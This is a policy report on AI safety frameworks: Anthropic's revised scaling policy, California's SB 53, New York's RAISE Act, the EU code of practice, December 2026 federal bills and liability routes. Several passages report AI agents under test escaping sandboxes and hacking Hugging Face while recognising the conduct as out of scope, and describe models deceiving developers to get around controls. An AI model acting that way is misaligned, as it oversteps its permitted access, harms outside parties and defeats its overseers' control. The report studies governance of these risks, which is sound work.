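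- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a longer laboratory trial had not shown clearly that the risk was high, and by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
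- One company probably could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds public safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. GovAI noted that the fixed protections at Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds stayed in place. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, a freedom any company has without a policy.

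In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that all AI companies' safety promises were worthless. A Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

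Anthropic could reasonably reply that an honest, limited promise is better than one it expected to break, but this concedes a lot. A commitment to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment as such cases came closer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, though neither offered to stop first. Their condition is that several leading companies in several countries stop together under terms that everyone can verify.

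Under the Seoul text, signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons, so Anthropic comes out somewhat better than this suggests. Stelling and colleagues describe Anthropic's explanation as extensive but found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. On that reading, Anthropic gave up more of the substance of the pledge but followed its rule for making changes, while the other two made smaller changes and arguably broke that rule. The pledge created no body to decide whether a company had broken it.

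### Companies as their own judges

Under most of these frameworks, the company chooses the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. It can then revise the threshold. Anthropic provides the best examples, because it publishes the most about its own compliance:

- In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It judged that this and other small lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the limit to six months.
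- In May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It activated level 3 safeguards the same month.
- In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

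Nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to overrule these decisions, though each may well have been right. A three-day delay is trivial, and a longer interval could allow better tests. This list doesn't show that Anthropic is the worst offender, because companies that publish less may have made worse decisions that nobody knows about.

Other companies have some internal checks. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group, but a board committee can reverse their decision. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for internal audit.

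Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and classed voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest institutional design. Rost included them anyway because they govern the most capable systems in practice. One person made all the ratings, and Rost presents the results as hypotheses, but the complaint that these commitments lack outside authority matches findings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute.

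Outside review is the natural remedy, and a few companies have moved towards it. Besides G42's annual audits, Anthropic now requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's board, can also request such a review and approve the reviewers. But when Anthropic announced the requirement in February, none of its models yet required a review.

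Some jurisdictions now require safety frameworks by law. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by writing separate compliance documents while keeping their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI remains free to loosen those additional practices.

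## Safety frameworks written into law in California, New York and the European Union

California was the first US state to require safety frameworks by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union instead combines binding duties with a voluntary code on how to meet them.

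### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the online archive AGORA, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

These limits probably exclude most of the companies that broke the Seoul pledge. Of the eight signatories that never published a safety framework, IBM and Samsung are well above the revenue threshold, but SB 53 would apply to them only if they had trained a large enough model. Most of the others are start-ups. So the law mainly affects companies that already had a framework, by making it harder for them to drop or ignore it.

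A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

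The duty to "describe" an approach is weak. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The duty to comply is stronger. For example, a company's framework might promise not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons until certain safeguards are in place. Before 2026, a company that broke this promise risked criticism, but now California's Attorney General can sue it. If the company had only promised to "consider appropriate safeguards", the Attorney General would struggle to win a case over the same release.

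The first of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute doesn't define the last phrase, but the Frontier Model Forum's guidance is an obvious candidate. This gives coalition standards a role in the law, though a much weaker one than Nevada gave the payment card standard. A company could explain that it does not follow the Forum's biosafety threshold and still comply. But if it wrote that it did follow the threshold, the state could enforce the Forum's text as part of that promise.

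SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not stop the company from weakening its framework, and it sets no standard for the justification.

Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a model card. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

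### Incidents, penalties and enforcement

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the congresswoman complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". California might not require developers to report such a break-in. When nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, they have to report it only if the model deceived them to get around their controls,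 in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. A fine of that size is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. It would matter little to larger companies, although a public finding that they had broken a safety promise could do them more harm.

In an early public accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law and read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work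 autonomously for long periods. To win a case like this, the Attorney General would have to prove what ambiguous wording in a company's own framework meant.

It may also be unclear which document counts as a company's framework under the statute when the company, like Anthropic or OpenAI, keeps a compliance document alongside its voluntary framework. The statute defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, which could cover the voluntary documents too. A company would presumably argue that only its compliance document binds it.

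Official information about how the law is working will arrive slowly. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblower complaints.

### How SB 53 compares with the Seoul pledge

| Subject | Seoul pledge | SB 53 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one | Publish one and comply with it | Goes further |
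| Thresholds | Set them and explain the choice | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Roughly matches |
| Safeguards | Explain how they keep risk below the threshold | Describe how the company applies them | Roughly matches |
| Outside assessment | Explain what part outsiders play, "if at all" | Describe the approach and report on it for each model | Goes slightly further |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the reasons | Publish the reasons within 30 days | Goes further |
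| Serious incidents | No deadline for reports | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Goes further |
| Whistleblowers | No promise | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Goes further |
| Risk assessment before and during training | As appropriate | No explicit duty | Left out |
| Stopping when the risk is too high | Neither develop nor deploy the model | No duty | Left out |
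| Labels for AI-generated images | Reaffirmed from the White House list | No duty, though other laws cover labels | Left out |

The most important gap in SB 53 is the lack of a stopping rule. A developer could find that its model had crossed a dangerous threshold, publish a summary of that finding and release the model anyway, if its framework allowed this. The state can enforce a stopping rule only against a company that has written one for itself, and only until the company removes it. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

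### Whether lawmakers drew on voluntary practice

California's legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did.

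The findings do not name a particular coalition standard. The Seoul pledge cannot have been the original source, because California's earlier bill, SB 1047, already included written safety protocols when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, early enough to have influenced him.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. Within about a month of the report's final release, Wiener amended SB 53 to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces the law's basic approach to the same report. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and the government can check their claims.

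Some of SB 53's wording may also come from industry coalitions. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", a term the Frontier Model Forum had already used in the titles of its publications. SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from people inside and outside the company, which closely resembles the third White House commitment of 2023. Both phrases were common in the field by 2025, so they are only moderate evidence that the drafters borrowed from a coalition.

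What legislators removed is at least as informative. To address opponents' concerns, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- made risk assessments of internally used models confidential
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers

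Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Lawmakers dropped the requirement for independent audits of frameworks, which few companies had promised, but kept the requirement for the frameworks themselves, which matched what leading companies already did. They therefore seem to have written into law mostly what was already normal at the largest developers, plus incident reports and whistleblower protection.

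### New York follows California

New York's legislature at first passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes that version as requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The ban would have been a legal version of the Seoul stopping rule, with courts rather than companies deciding which risks were unreasonable.

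Governor Kathy Hochul objected in a memorandum that New York's AI safety bill lacked "adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders then strengthened the governor's proposal.

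Governor Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and no longer bans unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act also defines large developers by revenue rather than computing power, which narrows the group with the heaviest duties.

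New York kept two stricter details, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A more important difference may be that the final law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If the office specified what a threshold or a risk assessment must contain, New York could fill gaps that California's legislature left to companies.

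New York's lawmakers took most of their final text from California's SB 53 rather than from companies or coalitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had presented the law as a blueprint for other states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law built around frameworks and incident reports. A practice that a few companies started in 2023 has now spread to three states, but New York and Illinois are only weak additional evidence of industry influence because they had California's law to copy.

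### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not they sign any voluntary commitment. Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 (DLA Piper, 2025). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under these duties but not under SB 53.

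Article 55 is too general for engineers to work out from it which tests to run. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides the detail, and its safety and security chapter covers the riskiest models. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

No company has to sign the code. Until formal European standards are ready, a signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act's duties. A company that refuses must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which brings extra work and legal uncertainty. If two developers each train a model above the threshold and only the first signs, the Commission can check the first developer's tests and reports against the code. The second can't skip testing, but it might use entirely different tests if it explains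 why they satisfy Article 55.

The chapter follows the usual structure of a safety framework, and a signatory goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This restores the stopping rule that California left out, although the company still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

| Subject | Seoul pledge | New York, as amended | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
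| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where risks require it |
| Stopping when the risk is too high | Promised | No duty | Promised by signatories |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Describe the approach | Expected, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |

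The code also requires signatories to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation". Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold in September 2025, two months after the code came out. Google had signed the code, and the threshold has the same name as the risk in the code. This is fairly good evidence that the code changed the company's internal rules, though Google DeepMind presented the threshold as building on its own research.

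Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul pledges and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it was willing to support loosely worded standards but not a detailed one that a regulator would use. Mistral signed the code but still had no public framework in June 2026. This is consistent with the code, which asks companies to give the full framework to the AI Office rather than to the public.

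The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them with fines. During that year the AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes or withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

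#### How much of the code already existed

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and colleagues compared the code's third draft with frameworks, model cards and other documents that more than a dozen companies had already published. They searched these documents for passages relevant to each measure in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

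This makes it hard to argue that regulators invented most of the draft. But a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it matches. If the draft called for independent testing of every model and a company wrote that it "may" involve outside experts, that passage was a precedent for the measure, but the company had not committed to the same practice. Stelling and colleagues warned that the results did not indicate legal compliance. The final version also reduced the 16 commitments to ten, so the findings don't fully apply to it.

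The study shows overlap but doesn't establish who influenced whom. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it supports the drafting of codes, and companies commented on the drafts. The experts therefore probably drew on existing frameworks, but the EU evidence is less direct than the California legislature's explicit finding.

### Does codification fix a floor or freeze weak practice?

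Supporters see these laws as a minimum standard. Competition tempts companies to drop costly voluntary practices, and a legal duty reduces that temptation because a company's largest rivals have to do the same. Ziosi and colleagues add that regulators do not yet know which safety rules work, and they see SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for better ones. On this argument, even a modest law can be valuable if it makes companies disclose information they would otherwise keep private.

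Critics worry that lawmakers will write today's weak practice into law and then consider the problem solved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 is hard to update and would rather have federal agencies set binding standards. Under its proposal, agencies could still identify the best practices that emerge from voluntary industry commitments and make them minimum requirements. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked that government, "not AI companies", set the standards.

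California's statute partly supports the critics' view on updating. Lawfare describes a feedback loop in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law every year. But the text limits these recommendations to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The department can recommend that the law cover more companies, but the statute doesn't require it to propose stronger duties, and the legislature has to pass any change.

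SB 53 prescribes so little content that a company can still improve its safety framework whenever it likes. A greater danger than freezing frameworks in place is that companies will promise less, because vague promises become more attractive once specific ones can lead to lawsuits.

Several companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but several also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. This pattern could result from laws that reward complete documents and penalise firm commitments, but it could also result from stronger competition, which Anthropic mentioned when it rewrote its policy. A better test would compare how each promise is worded in a company's legal compliance document and in its voluntary framework. If the firmest promises consistently appeared only in the voluntary version, the law would probably be the cause.

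This is less of a problem under the EU code, which sets out what a framework must contain. A signatory that removed its risk levels would not meet the code, however well it explained the decision. New York could use its rulemaking power to similar effect. The argument that the law sets a floor is much stronger where a public body can decide whether a framework is good enough.

### The federal bills of December 2026

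Congress began with a draft that resembled the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which defined several of the same terms as SB 53, including "frontier AI framework" and "large frontier developer", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. IAPP's *A view from DC* judged that it would "nationalize the model" from the states, but with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

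In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. Baeza Garcia (2026) writes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it proposes audits and transparency reports. The bill was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By early December there were three serious federal bills, all of which went well beyond the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

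| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | A licensing process | No binding federal safety standards |
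| Control over release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | The developer needs approval first | The government can block a dangerous model |

The Seoul pledge let each company decide whether to release a model, but all three bills would let the government overrule the company's decision. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which none of the coalition standards had done.

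The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's condition for a pause is that its competitors stop too. A federal limit would partly meet that condition, because it would apply to American rivals but not to developers abroad.

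The bills still include ideas from the industry. Senator Schiff (2026) welcomed AI companies' calls for regulation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He described independent monitors inside the companies as one of the most promising suggestions and wanted legislation to require them at every company. He introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

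Anthropic supported SB 53, but in October it circulated a draft bill of its own that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

A different problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework is that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The December bills would face much the same difficulty, because lawmakers who copy the duty to publish a framework from companies cannot also copy a reliable test for dangerous models if no company has one.

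Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim considers the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. But the government would probably need some of that time to develop tests good enough to justify blocking a model.

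## How a voluntary standard can bind without being copied into a statute

Deception law, negligence law, safe harbours and contracts can each give a safety standard some legal force, even if no statute requires companies to follow it. Most precedents come from other industries, but several lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026 have begun to apply these older rules to AI safety.

### Deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement:

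- A company makes a claim, omits something or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be among those it misleads.
- The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material.

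The FTC has already used this law in an online privacy case against a company that claimed to follow a coalition's code. In 2011 Google settled charges over its social network Buzz by accepting an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A year later the FTC accused Google of breaking the order. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, but placed them anyway. The FTC's complaint also cited Google's claim to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body whose members must disclose how they collect data. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

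The FTC could seek that fine only because of the earlier order. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so a company that broke an AI safety promise would usually face an order first, and a fine only if it then violated the order.

An AI company that falsely claimed to follow the Frontier Model Forum's guidance could be in much the same position as Google. The company would probably argue that the claim was not material to its customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may not care how its developer tests for biological weapons, since those tests mainly protect other people. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Deception law would probably not cover that, because it requires only that a company describe its practices accurately.

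Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating the two companies, after both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside websites. Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. It asked for marketing materials and records of safety incidents, which would let the agency compare what the companies promised with what they did.

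Deception law gives some legal weight even to a pledge with no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord six companies signed in September 2026 "morally binding." A signatory that did nothing might face no penalty under the accord itself, but it would risk a deception case if it told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls when none had.

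#### The state suits

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", along with messages assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The assurances to parents are a stronger basis for a deception claim than the mission statement, because they are specific enough to be true or false. Courts usually dismiss vague boasts like the mission statement as "puffery" that no reasonable consumer relies on.

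California's suit, filed on 16 November, is more directly about safety frameworks. It concerns a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, environments built to keep a model from reaching outside systems. The state alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

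If the state can prove this, OpenAI's internal rules become evidence against it. Breaking an internal rule can help show that a public statement about the company's practices was false, even though breaking the rule is not illegal in itself.

SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California sued OpenAI under two older laws: its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which does not depend on any promise. The state may have chosen these laws because it would not have to link OpenAI's statements to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

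California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court similarly counted each misleading communication to OpenAI's users, the penalty could far exceed anything available under SB 53.

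OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. The first argument may have some political force, but it's a poor defence to a claim of deception, since other companies' problems would not make OpenAI's own statements accurate.

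### Negligence and industry custom

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm. Industry custom is mainly relevant to whether the defendant took reasonable care. If most companies in an industry take a precaution, the claimant can argue that a company that skipped it was careless. The defendant can argue that skipping it was reasonable if almost no companies take it.

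*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic case on the limits of that argument. Two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings that would have led their captains to take shelter, and they lost the barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available device.

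A court might judge frontier AI developers by industry custom, which a handful of those same developers set. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum tested dangerous models in weak sandboxes, their shared practice would help each of them in court, but a judge could still find that it fell short of reasonable care.

Courts can accept voluntary standards as evidence without treating them as conclusive. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* cites a 2000 case about a child's injury on a school playground, in which a South Carolina appeals court described evidence of industry standards as "often highly probative". In a 2012 case against the cruise line Royal Caribbean, a federal court likewise considered advisory guidelines admissible but not conclusive.

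Fryc writes that courts are already using frameworks such as NIST's to define reasonable care in AI cases, but the decisions cited for this concern playgrounds, cruise ships, cars and tyres. They don't show that courts already treat AI standards the same way, though it's quite plausible that courts will.

Following a standard also doesn't fully protect a company from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Fryc lists cases in which manufacturers met industry standards but could still face punitive damages, including one where the manufacturer knew of a remaining risk and neither fixed it nor warned people. Frontier developers could be unusually exposed here because they publish detailed accounts of what might go wrong with their models.

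In at least one negligence case against an AI company, the claimants rely on the company's own written rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI for negligence and strict liability over defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. Their amended complaint of October 2025 cites changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They allege that OpenAI had told ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, then replaced this with an instruction to keep talking.

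This use of a company's rules doesn't require deciding what the industry standard is. The parents can argue that OpenAI knew of a safer approach because its own rules once required it. Courts usually treat such rules as evidence rather than as the legal standard, partly because a company would otherwise be worse off for setting itself stricter rules than the law requires.

### The private suit over the Hugging Face breach

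On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST is the only plaintiff, although Duball calls the case a class action. The suit is not a negligence case and does not ask for damages.

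LASST sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing mainly that the company broke California's anti-hacking statute, which applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

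AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps LASST only partly, because it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a report on a small news site, LASST cites evidence that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A court would still have to decide whether an agent's recognition counts as the company's knowledge.

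LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach instead of doing other work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue over staff time diverted in a similar way, but that association had diverted 200 to 250 hours. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Voluntary standards play only a small part in the reported arguments. LASST claims that OpenAI unfairly makes others pay for its unsafe decisions, and alludes to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The letter is a joint industry statement, but its advice is for other organisations. LASST uses it to show who bears the cost, not that OpenAI failed to meet a standard of its own.

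A negligence claim by Hugging Face would be a much better test. Hugging Face suffered the breach directly, and it would need to prove only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, not that anyone there knew about the attack. It could point to LASST's allegation that OpenAI left out its usual cyber safety classifiers when it tested the agents' hacking skills, and compare the alleged omission with other developers' practices and any coalition guidance on containing models. OpenAI could answer that every major lab has the same problem, but *The T.J. Hooper* would allow the court to reject that answer. Under AB 316, OpenAI could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

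Hugging Face has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" for this, which Bot Mutiny's account does not explain. Hugging Face may be reluctant to sue an AI developer because its business depends on them. If so, negligence law will be a weak way to enforce standards when the main victims are other firms in the industry.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour benefits a company more predictably than negligence law does, because the legislature decides in advance which standard counts. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main AI example. It bans a few intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

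The defence is narrower than summaries usually suggest. Under one of its options, a company avoids liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review process and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's risk management profile for generative AI. The company can use another nationally or internationally recognised framework instead. A company that follows NIST's profile but never reviews its own systems cannot use this option. The defence also does not apply to a negligence suit by a private person, because it covers only actions under the Act.

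Other states have given the same standards quite different effects. In Fryc's comparison, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system rather than one that develops it.

| Law or bill | Standard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | NIST or another recognised framework | A defence if the company's own review finds the violation |
| Colorado, original 2024 text | NIST, ISO 42001 or another recognised framework | A duty for deployers, and a defence for developers and deployers |
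| Montana SB 212 | External standards in general | A duty to consider them when using AI in critical infrastructure |
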